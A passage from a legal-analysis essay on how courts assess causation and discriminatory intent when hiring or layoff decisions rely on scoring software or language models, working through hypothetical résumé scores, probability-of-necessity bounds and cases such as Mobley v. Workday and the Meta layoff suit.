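Suppose an employer uses a program that scores résumés out of 100 and hires everyone who scores at least 70. The program takes off 5 points for a protected trait. The employer asked for this deduction, so its forbidden motive is undisputed and only causation is at issue.

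### Four rejected applicants

Applicant A's résumé earns 72 points, but the deduction lowers the score to 67, and the employer rejects A. Without the trait, A would have the job, so the trait is a but-for cause and A wins under every test.

Applicant B's résumé earns 64 and the program records 59. The trait counted against B, but B would have failed without the deduction too.

Applicant C's résumé earns 74. The program takes off 5 points for the trait and another 5 for a lawful reason, such as having no forklift licence, which leaves 64. Removing only one deduction would raise the score to 69, still a point short, so neither is a but-for cause by itself.

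Applicant D's résumé earns 78, and the same two deductions reduce the score to 68. If either deduction were removed, D would have 73 and the job. Both are therefore but-for causes, and the employer cannot defend itself by pointing to the licence.

| Reason for the 5-point deduction | A (72, recorded as 67) | B (64, recorded as 59) | C (74, recorded as 64) | D (78, recorded as 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
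| Race or sex, under Title VII | Wins, with full remedies | Violation, but only a declaration, some injunctions and fees | Same as B | Wins, with full remedies |
| Age, private employer | Wins | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Age, federal agency | Wins, with full remedies | Violation, but only forward-looking relief such as an injunction | Same as B | Wins, with full remedies |
| A public employee's protected speech | Wins | Loses | Loses | Wins |
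| Reporting fraud, under Sarbanes-Oxley | Wins | Loses if the employer's proof is clear and convincing | Same as B | Wins |

The rule for federal agencies comes from the Supreme Court's *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), a suit by a pharmacist at a veterans' hospital. The Court explained it with a scoring rule much like this one. An employer gives a 35-year-old 90 points and a 55-year-old 85 on lawful criteria, then deducts five points from everyone over 40. The older employee loses the promotion with 80 points, but she would also have lost with 85, so her position is the same as B's.

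The Court held that the agency would still have broken the law. Federal personnel decisions must be "made free from any discrimination based on age", and in that phrase "based on age" describes the discrimination. Age therefore has to be the but-for cause of the five lost points, but it need not be the but-for cause of the lost promotion. An employee can get the job, back pay or compensatory damages, though, only by showing that age changed the result. Justice Sotomayor added that an applicant might recover out-of-pocket costs, such as the cost of preparing for a test that only older applicants had to take.

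Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that under this rule an employee could sue even after winning the promotion. For example, an applicant whose score was cut from 80 to 75 could sue despite being hired. Thomas also noted that Title VII's section on federal employment has the same wording, so the rule presumably covers race and sex there.

The wording can also hurt applicants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify a consumer when it takes adverse action "based in whole or in part on" a credit report. The Court has read those words to require but-for causation. Under that reading, if a lender's program took off 5 points for a bad credit report, the lender would have to notify A and D but not B or C.

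When a program is this simple, the burden of proof matters much less than it did for Hopkins, because either side can do the subtraction and show that 69 is below the pass mark of 70. But the question is what the employer would have done, and the score may not settle that. If the employer's records show that it hired people who scored 69 when it was short of staff, C can argue that the pass mark was not the real rule.

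### What else changes when the trait changes

The choice of what to compare is also easy to miss when there is a fixed pass mark. Suppose instead that one job goes to the highest scorer. Ruth and Maria have the trait, and Paul does not. Their résumés earn 72, 73 and 70. After the deductions Ruth has 67 and Maria 68, so Paul gets the job. If Ruth did not have the trait and nothing else changed, she would have 72 and get the job. If the program stopped deducting points from anyone, Maria would get it.

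*Bostock*'s instruction to change one thing at a time suggests changing only Ruth's trait, which gives her a but-for claim. The same method gives Maria one too, even though there was only one job. *Babb* describes the question as whether the result would have differed if the employer had not taken age into account, which suggests removing the deduction for everyone. Ruth then has no but-for claim. The two methods always agree if the pass mark is 70 and there are enough jobs for everyone who reaches it.

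Changing only one fact can also be difficult. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, argues that the majority in *Bostock* changed both the employee's sex and his sexual orientation when it replaced a gay man with a woman attracted to men. Krishnamurthi and Mitchell Berman propose that a court should not change one of the employer's known reasons in order to preserve a fact that was not a known reason. On that view, the right comparison is with a gay woman, whom the employer would probably have fired too. Krishnamurthi supports the result in *Bostock* but concludes that the but-for test is the wrong basis for it.

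The same problem can arise in software. Suppose a program takes off 5 points when a box marked "gay" is ticked, and an expert changes a gay man's sex to female. His score rises by 5 points if the program fills in the box by comparing his sex with his partner's, but not if he ticked the box himself. The *Bostock* test holds his attraction to men constant, so he should win in both cases, but in the second an expert who changed only the sex field would report that sex made no difference. Krishnamurthi points out that bisexual applicants have a worse problem. If the program takes off points for being attracted to both men and women, changing a bisexual man's sex to female produces a bisexual woman who loses the same points.

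### Two reasons, each of them sufficient

C was rejected for two reasons that were each enough without the other, like the woman whom Harper's prejudiced laboratory rejected. The Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) left room for an argument on C's behalf. Joshua Banka had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and experts could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin. The Court held that the heroin had to be a but-for cause of his death for the dealer to face a 20-year minimum sentence. But it noted a special rule for cases where each of several causes was sufficient. It did not need to decide whether to apply that rule, since nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. C can show that the trait alone was sufficient, because it would have lowered the score from 74 to 69.

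Bavli's proposed test, the necessary element of a sufficient set, would count the trait as a cause of C's rejection. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern instead measure a factor's degree of responsibility, which they define as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other facts one must change before the outcome depends on that factor. For A and D, *k* is 0, so the trait has full responsibility. For C, the outcome depends on the trait only if the deduction for the licence is removed, so *k* is 1 and the trait has a responsibility of one half.

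Both ideas have a weakness when applied to scores, because their results depend on how someone describes the arithmetic. B's 64 could be described as 74 less 10 points for lack of experience. The trait would then have been enough to reject B without the lawful deduction, so it becomes a cause under Bavli's test and has the same responsibility of one half. Most low scores can be described as high scores less some lawful deductions, so many rejected applicants with the trait could make this argument. The but-for test gives the same answer under any description, which is a good reason for courts to keep it when they review scores.

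The but-for test's answer is harder to defend when the lawful reason played no part in the decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit only for men and turns everyone else away. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. It would also have refused a man with her credit or a woman with good credit. The but-for test therefore finds that neither her sex nor her credit was a cause, although the bank never looked at her credit.

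Urbaniak and colleagues resolve this with the theory of actual causality, which holds some of the actual facts constant while changing the suspected cause. Alice did not fail a credit check, and a man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her sex was the cause. The plurality in *Price Waterhouse* would probably agree, because it required the lawful reason to have influenced the employer when it made the decision. The lawful deduction did influence C's score, so C would still lose the job.

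A program that applies its rules in order and stops at the first failure would produce cases like Alice's. In such cases, the evidence can depend on which method an expert chooses. SHAP, a popular method for dividing a model's output among its inputs, tends to give Alice's sex and her credit about equal shares. A court that relied on it would conclude that the bank rejected her partly because of her credit.

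### When the answer varies from run to run

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose an employer asks a model once whether to reject an applicant, and the answer is yes. The applicant's expert later asks the same question 100 times and gets 38 rejections. Another 100 runs with the trait changed produce 30. If the employer had turned the randomness off, the model would have given practically the same answer each time, and the applicant would be in the position of A or B.

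A gap of 8 between two sets of 100 runs is weak evidence. If the trait made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. If thousands more runs confirmed the two rates, the expert would have shown that the model is more likely to reject people with the trait, but not that the trait caused this rejection. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) treats these as separate findings. Experiments can show that a system uses a protected input, but a plaintiff who wants damages has to show what caused one decision.

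Judea Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) expresses the but-for question as a probability. Here it is the probability that the model would not have rejected the applicant without the trait, given that she had the trait and the model did reject her. Let *p* be the rejection rate with the trait, 0.38, and *q* the rate with the trait changed, 0.30. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that if the groups being compared do not differ in other ways that matter,

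max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*.

The lower bound is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%, and the upper bound is 0.38/0.38, or 100%.

The range is wide because the experiment counts rejections without showing which runs would have ended differently. If each run were replayed with the same random draws and only the trait changed, the 30 rejections without the trait might all occur in runs that also ended in rejection with it. The trait would then have caused the other 8 of the 38 rejections, or 21%. Alternatively, all 30 might occur in runs where the model accepted the applicant with the trait. The trait would then have caused all 38 rejections and prevented 30 others. If the trait never helps anyone, the second case is impossible and the probability is exactly 21%.

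The balance of probabilities requires the side with the burden of proof to show a probability above 50%. A worker suing over age can establish only that the probability that age caused her rejection is at least 21%, so she loses unless she has other evidence. In a Title VII sex case, the burden is on the employer to show that it would have rejected the applicant anyway. If the court accepts that being a woman never helps an applicant, 79% of these rejections would have happened regardless of sex, and the employer succeeds. Without that assumption, the employer cannot rule out that sex made the difference in every rejection, so its defence fails. The assumption therefore helps the employer, although it sounds like a concession to the plaintiff. It may also be false, since a model could treat the same trait as an advantage in one run and a disadvantage in another.

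The lower bound passes 50% when the trait more than doubles the rejection rate, for example from 30 runs to 61. American courts have used the same threshold for harmful products, and a federal court in California required it in a 2004 case about breast implants and cancer. Tian and Pearl consider the threshold conservative, because the true probability can be higher than the lower bound. The data can also favour the employer. If the model rejected the applicant in 90 runs with the trait and 70 without it, the probability is at most 30/90, or 33%.

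More facts about the applicant can narrow the range for the probability that a trait caused a rejection. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example that carries over to hiring. Suppose half the applicants want warehouse jobs and half want office jobs. In the warehouse group, the model rejects 40% of applicants with the trait and 10% of those without it. In the office group, it rejects 10% with the trait and 80% without it. Overall, the model rejects 25% of the people who have the trait and would reject 45% of the same people without it. But of every 100 people with the trait whom the model rejects, 80 wanted warehouse jobs, and the trait caused at least 60 of those 80 rejections. For a rejected warehouse applicant with the trait, the probability that it caused her rejection is therefore at least 75%, although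 she would appear to have no case if she relied on the overall rates.

Testing on the wrong people can mislead just as badly. In a hypothetical lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a trial of a painkiller recorded 16 deaths per 1,000 patients who took it and 14 per 1,000 who did not. These figures suggest a 12.5% chance that the drug caused the death of a user who died. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users already account for all 28, so the drug killed both users who died. An expert who tests a hiring model on a general sample of résumés could be as wrong about the actual applicants.

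### Whether the luck stays the same

These calculations assume that the random factors in a run could have stayed the same while the trait changed. Tian and Pearl warn that this assumption fails where chance is built into the process, as in quantum physics. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for treating a language model's random choices as truly random. On this view, anyone who wants to know how a model might have answered a different question can ask it that question and ignore the original answer.

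For the rejected applicant, this gives a 70% probability that the model would have accepted her without the trait, which would satisfy a court. But if the trait had no effect, the same reasoning would still give 62%, because the model accepts her in 62 runs out of 100 with the trait unchanged. Beckers was not writing about discrimination law, and a court could not use the method to decide causation, because almost anyone rejected by a lenient model would win.

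Other researchers, whose work Beckers discusses, have developed a method that favours answers close to the original one, which in effect keeps the luck the same. For a model that answers with a single yes or no, this makes it impossible for the trait to help in some runs and hurt in others, so the probability is 21%. The method is closer to *Bostock*'s test than a fresh run is, because a fresh run changes the luck as well as the trait. However, it requires access to the way the model draws its random choices, and the companies selling the most popular models do not give that access. Beckers also objects that the method replaces the model's own way of drawing them with another. The answer to whether this woman lost her job because of the trait would then depend partly on an engineering choice unrelated to motive.

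A court can avoid the problem where the statute does not require but-for causation. If the trait raises an applicant's risk of rejection from 30% to 38%, she is at a disadvantage before the model produces its output, much like the 55-year-old in *Babb* who was docked five points. That supports a finding that the trait played a part, whatever the output. She would still need to prove more to get the job or damages.

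### When a graduation year counts as age

The software that scored the warehouse applicant had her graduation year but not her age. If it deducted 5 points for 1990 and she was in A's position, the year was a but-for cause of her rejection. But the statute forbids decisions made because of age, so she also has to show that the deduction for the year was a deduction for age.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). The owners of a paper company fired their technical director, Walter Biggins, when he was 62 and a few weeks short of the ten years' service that would have secured his pension. A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court upheld the verdict largely because the firing had cost him the pension. The Supreme Court sent the case back. It reasoned that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", because an employee under 40 may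 have spent a whole career at the company while an older one may have just arrived. Firing Biggins to avoid paying the pension violated employee benefits law but was not in itself age discrimination.

*Hazen Paper* left open the possibility that pension status is a proxy for age if the employer supposes that the two go together and acts on that belief. By the same reasoning, an employer that marks down 1990 graduates because it wants younger managers is using age. An employer that marks them down because it thinks their training is out of date has a better defence, provided that it would not also mark down a 58-year-old who graduated in 2015. If it would, the concern about training looks like a pretext. The defence also fails if the employer assumes that older people cannot keep up, which the Court described as the essence of age discrimination.

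The applicant can also argue that a graduation year is less distinct from age than years of service are. A 35-year-old can have nine years' service, but in 2026 no 35-year-old can have graduated in 1990. An expert who changed only her age to 35 would therefore be testing an impossible person. If the expert changes both her age and her graduation year, the applicant regains the 5 points and age looks like a but-for cause. Some older applicants graduated late and lose no points, but everyone who loses points for graduating in 1990 is older.

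British law gives more weight to this kind of overlap. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that using a criterion with an "exact correspondence" to a protected trait is direct discrimination. British courts have treated the state pension age as an exact proxy for sex, because it once differed for men and women. They have treated pregnancy the same way, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. Like pregnancy, a 1990 graduation year is found only among members of the protected group, but judges might not extend the rule that far. Even if they did, the claimant might lose, because an employer can justify direct age discrimination if it has a good enough reason.

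American courts find it harder when the model learned the deduction from data, because then nobody at the company may have assumed anything about graduation years and age. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest checking whether an input has a real causal connection with what the employer wants to predict. Hair length correlates with sex but has nothing to do with repaying a loan, whereas a postcode can properly affect the price of flood insurance. To test the warehouse's model, an expert could retrain it with each applicant's actual age included. If the graduation year then stopped affecting the score, it had been standing in for age. If it still affected the score, it probably carried some other information, such as how recent the training was. Under *Hazen Paper*, an applicant who showed that the graduation year stood in for age would still have to connect that finding to the employer's reasons,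 for example by showing that the employer knew about it and kept using the software.

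## What courts have decided about intent behind automated tools

Courts have so far looked for an unlawful motive in the people who wrote, sold or used a program. No judge in the cases below found that software had a motive of its own. Several of the best-known cases have produced no decision about motive, because the parties settled or the judge has considered only the complaint.

### An instruction in the code

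Motive is easiest to prove when somebody has written the forbidden rule down. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and took applications through its own software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued the company in 2022. It alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result. One of them got an interview after resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth, in effect applying the *Bostock* test to her own case.

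The company denied wrongdoing and settled *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the claim. The alleged rule was an ordinary age limit that a person had chosen, although people often describe the case as the first settlement over AI in hiring. The rule would have raised a problem of causation only for an applicant who was over the limit and also unqualified. That applicant would be in the same position as Alice, the bank customer whose credit nobody checked.

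*United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals decision from Chicago, shows how far a court can go in inferring intent from a program's design. Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Federal law forbids "spoofing", which means bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Coscia's program placed a small order he wanted filled on one side of the market and several large orders on the other. The large orders made other traders think the price was about to move, so they adjusted their prices and filled his small order. The program then cancelled the large orders, all within a fraction of a second.

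Traders often cancel orders, so cancelling alone proves little about intent. But the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work as decoys. The program cancelled them after a set time, when the small order traded, or as soon as any part of a large order traded. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia compared his large orders to stop-loss orders, many of which also never trade. The judges upheld his conviction, reasoning that people who place stop-loss orders want them to trade if the price reaches a certain level, while Coscia's program was designed to avoid trading the large orders.

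The same reasoning could work in a hiring case. If a feature of a scoring program has no plausible use except to keep older people out, that is good evidence of why somebody asked for it. Coscia, however, commissioned the program, explained its purpose and ran it himself. Prosecutors did worse when these roles were split between people. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote a custom trading program for Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 the trial judge threw out the conspiracy charge against Thakkar, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Suing a vendor over a tool its customers misused is more like prosecuting Thakkar than prosecuting Coscia, although a civil plaintiff has a lower standard of proof to meet.

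### Knowing the effect: *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. The main ruling on intent is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible, so Mobley has not proved the facts she accepted.

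Workday first argued that it is a software vendor, not an employer. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a company can be an agent when employers delegate to it a task that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet maker would not qualify, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. Judge Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating the task to a program from delegating it to a person. She wrote that drawing such a distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

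At the hearing, Judge Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical. A vendor sells employers a screening tool that it knows rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college, but the employers don't know this. The lawyer acknowledged that nobody could bring a viable claim of intentional discrimination unless the employer knew. If the statutes didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable, even though the vendor had deliberately kept those applicants out. Judge Lin thought Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of employer, so the vendor would be liable as an agent that knew what its tool was doing.

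The hypothetical resembled Mobley's own situation, since he graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. But treating the vendor as an agent fills the gap in liability only if someone there intended to discriminate, and Mobley could not identify anyone who did.

Judge Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's intentional discrimination claims against Workday, though she accepted part of his argument. Workday argued that he had never alleged telling it his race or age. Lin found it plausible that its tools could detect both from his Morehouse degree, his 1995 graduation and his long work history. But he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. He argued that Workday knew of the tools' effects. Less than three weeks earlier, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, had repeated that such awareness is not enough to show intent, the same rule that defeated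 Helen Feeney's claim. The Ninth Circuit case was brought by a driver whom Uber had removed over low passenger ratings.

The tool's ability to recognise a Black applicant over 40 counted in Mobley's favour, but the court considered only Workday's purposes when asking who wanted to reject him. Scholars who would ask only about cause would find this inconsistent. They could say that if the software performs the employer's function, its use of race should count as the employer's. The best defence of the ruling is that Mobley's argument, as Judge Lin described it, was about what the company knew, so she did not have to decide whether proof that the tool itself lowered his score for going to Morehouse would have been enough.

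That question depends on the difference between knowing a tool's criterion and knowing its results, which the ruling leaves open. The vendor in the hypothetical knows that its tool rejects graduates of certain colleges. Mobley alleged that Workday knew fewer people like him got through. *Mobley* does not settle the intermediate case of a vendor whose engineers discover that a model has learned to mark down Morehouse graduates and leave it alone, much like the personnel director who renewed the warehouse contract.

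According to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge rejected claims that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She did so because the complaint did not contain enough facts, and she wrote that Mobley, the plaintiff, may ask to restore those claims if discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents, reveals evidence of intent.

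The surviving claims are for disparate impact. Judge Lin compared Mobley's 100 rejections to 100 similar applicants all failing with a single employer. The 1:50 a.m. email helped Mobley's disparate impact case because it suggested that software had rejected him without anyone reading his application. For an intentional discrimination claim, the same email has a drawback, because it leaves him without a recruiter to question about the reasons.

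### Workday after 2024

None of Judge Lin's later rulings has returned to intent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

Workday then argued that the age statute allows only employees, not job applicants, to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way, but Judge Lin rejected the argument in an order of March 6, 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported. She dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint had not explained how the tools would disadvantage people with physical disabilities, but she allowed another attempt. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summarized the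 order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

The plaintiffs then alleged that a hiring tool can treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of illness. Judge Lin let that claim continue on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she did so because the new allegations stayed within the changes she had permitted, so the ruling is not evidence that the tools work this way. She dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's own hiring because they went beyond those changes.

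She also allowed the claims under California's employment statute, which could prove more important. In her view, that statute makes Workday liable for its own conduct and not just for its customers' discrimination, so a plaintiff could sue the vendor without first identifying an employer that had a discriminatory motive.

The agency theory has a weakness that an appeals court might focus on. At common law, an agent acts under the control of the person it works for. But one of Judge Lin's reasons for allowing a suit against Workday was that its customers allegedly did not tightly control its tools. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control even if they rarely use it. They can switch features off, override individual results or end the contract. This is a fair reading of agency law, but it could help Workday, because the more control the customers have, the easier it is to argue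 that they made the decisions.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify their case against Workday as a class action. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.

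Workday also pointed to the plaintiffs' own statements, in which applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nearly everyone would report rejection or silence whatever the software did. By the plaintiffs' figures, which BIN 1340 reported, Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A bigger problem for the plaintiffs is that their expert, by Workday's account, declined to give an opinion on causation.

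Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the class wins certification and the case reaches trial, the jury will decide about the effects of Workday's tools. Unless the plaintiffs find evidence that lets them restore their intentional discrimination claims, the jury won't consider why anyone at Workday built the tools as they did.

### Two complaints

In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black technology worker, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan (*Harper v. Sirius XM*). He says he applied for about 150 jobs at the company and got one interview. He blames screening software from the vendor iCIMS, which he alleges relied on schools, past employers and ZIP codes that stand in for race. Unlike the plaintiff in *Mobley*, who sued the vendor, Harper sued only the employer. He alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

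Harper's intentional discrimination claim has the same gap that defeated Mobley's. A long run of rejections is some reason to suspect a common cause, but it can't show that anyone at Sirius XM knew what the software was relying on, let alone wanted it to. Harper could fill the gap with evidence that the company chose those inputs or kept them after a warning. Without that evidence, his best claim is disparate impact, for which he needs figures for other applicants as well as his own.

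In the District of Columbia case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025 over how Facebook delivers adverts for colleges. An advertiser picks an audience, and Meta's system decides which members of that audience see the advert. The group alleges that the system steered for-profit colleges' adverts disproportionately to Black users and public universities' adverts disproportionately to white users. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California had published tests in 2024 that found a similar pattern.

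In July 2025 the District's Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. The ruling addressed only the allegations, and Meta can still contest all of them. The District's Human Rights Act also forbids practices with a discriminatory effect, so the group does not have to prove what Meta wanted. If it tries to, the published tests help to show that Meta knew of the pattern, or could have known. But a judge who followed *Feeney* would want evidence that Meta kept the system because of the pattern, and the obvious alternative explanation is that Meta kept it because people clicked on the adverts.

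### The Meta layoffs

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the people selected for layoffs sued under pseudonyms on July 13, alleging that Meta targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the suit appears to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

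The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored employees with internal tools that drew on keystrokes, emails, browsing history and AI use, and that the scoring continued while people were on leave. An employee who spends ten weeks caring for a sick parent sends few emails and uses no AI tools, so their score drops. According to the complaint, quoted in *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026), the scoring "in effect penalized the employees for exercising their legal rights". This is the plaintiffs' main theory, and it does not depend on anyone disliking people who take leave.

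Meta answered with a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a personnel director. Doan stated that human managers, not AI, made every selection on documented criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure and location, and that no selection depended on leave or disability (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*).

The workers had agreed to settle disputes with Meta by private arbitration, so they asked the court only to stop the terminations in the meantime. Judge William Orrick refused a temporary order on July 17. To get one, the workers had to show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* describes how he assessed the five harms they listed. Damages or back pay could make up for four of them, such as the loss of health insurance and unvested shares. Orrick thought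 the fifth, losing immigration status, was probably irreparable. Four of the workers held visas that Meta sponsored, and would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four workers.

Orrick found that the claims raised "serious questions" but did not find that the workers were likely to win. They could describe their leave and their dismissals, but "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner (2026), in an analysis for Reuters, reported that Orrick felt bound to accept Meta's account because the workers had no evidence to rebut it. Neither side had yet been required to hand over documents. Orrick's July ruling was based on the evidence available then, and it left open how Meta had actually decided on the dismissals.

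Doan's statement also addresses a slightly different question from the one the workers raised. Managers could have made every selection themselves and still relied on ratings that a machine had lowered. Meta's criteria included past performance ratings, and the workers allege that performance reviews depended partly on how much people used AI. Meta denies this. If the workers are right, a manager could truthfully swear to having looked only at ratings even though taking leave had counted against people.

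That may be enough under the Family and Medical Leave Act. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a worker can win by proving that leave was a negative factor in the dismissal, whatever the employer intended. In *Liu v. Amway* (2003), a company dismissed a scientist during a round of job cuts while she was on leave after having a child. Her supervisor had given her low scores in the evaluation that decided who stayed. The appeals court sent her case back for trial because a jury could find that the leave had counted against her. A productivity score that treats weeks of leave as weeks of no output looks like an automated form of the same evaluation. Meta could reply that the score measures output, not leave, but that defence would be harder to sustain than the one about graduation years, because the leave caused the missing output.

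At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said the workers were also unlikely to get a longer-lasting order, because the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win. He thought arbitration suited their claims better, since they could ask an arbitrator for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Arbitration is confidential, so if an arbitrator decides whether a machine's score penalised leave, other workers may never see the reasoning.

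### The programmer's mind, or no mind at all

Courts outside the United States have dealt more directly with the fact that programs have no mind of their own, in cases unrelated to discrimination. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) concerned two companies whose programs had traded cryptocurrency with each other. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine, which ran the exchange, caused the program that supplied most of its price quotes to stop working. B2C2's trading program fell back on an emergency price that its author, Maxime Boonen, had written in for times when market data ran short. It sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

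Under Singapore law, Quoine could escape the contracts if B2C2 had known that the other side was making a fundamental mistake. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program up to the time of the contract. The majority asked whether he had included the emergency price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and meaning to profit from that. The courts found that he had not, so Quoine was in breach. Lord Mance, a former British judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

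Under the majority's approach, the warehouse applicant would have to find out what the vendor's engineers knew about graduation years while they were building and selling the model. Mance would have the court ask how a fair-minded recruiter would react to learning why her score was 41. Neither approach fits the warehouse case well. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it did exactly what Boonen had written, and the trial judge limited the ruling to programs of that kind. An engineer who trains a model on past hiring decisions may have no view about graduation years. The majority's approach in *Quoine* would then lead a court to find that the engineer knew nothing, and the applicant would lose.

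An Australian court considered the more basic question of whether an automated output was a decision at all. In 2014 the tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter stating that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would clear his tax debt, including interest. A computer had produced the letter after an officer entered some details into a template. Mr Pintarich paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and the officer had never reached the conclusion stated in the letter.

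Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must keep up with how governments now make decisions. The majority's reasoning protects an agency from being held to a computer's mistake. But if a fully automated rejection is not a decision because nobody thought about it, someone who wants to challenge the reasons for it might have no decision to challenge. American employment law avoids this problem because Title VII makes it unlawful for an employer to "fail or refuse to hire" someone for a prohibited reason, and a company can do that without anyone thinking about it.

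### No mixed-motive ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied a mixed-motive test to a model's output. The American employment and advertising cases did not reach that test, for different reasons.

| Case | How far it got | Why nobody weighed mixed motives |
|---|---|---|
| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | Settlement, 2023 | No ruling, and the alleged rule gave age as the only reason |
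| *Mobley v. Workday* | Ruling on the complaint, 2024; class hearing in March 2027 | Judge Lin dismissed the intentional claims, and disparate impact does not depend on motive |
| Equal Rights Center's suit against Meta | Court refused to dismiss, 2025 | No findings of fact |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Complaint, 2025 | Allegations only |
| Meta layoffs | Temporary order refused, July 2026 | No evidence yet that a score affected any selection |

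To reach the mixed-motive test, a plaintiff has to keep an intentional discrimination claim alive long enough to show that a forbidden reason played some part in the decision, against a defendant who can also point to a lawful reason. *Mobley* makes it hard to keep such a claim alive for anyone who starts with only a string of rejections. The warehouse applicant would be better off than most if she could learn that her graduation year had lowered her score, because she would then know one of the criteria. She would still need to show that somebody at the vendor or the employer knew it too.

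People who write plain-language instructions for a language model leave better evidence of their purpose. The closest thing to a test of mixed motives may therefore be the litigation over humanities grants that federal staff cancelled after using ChatGPT to sort them. The dispute is about the staff's purpose, and their prompts help to show it.

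## Prompts, settings and logs as evidence

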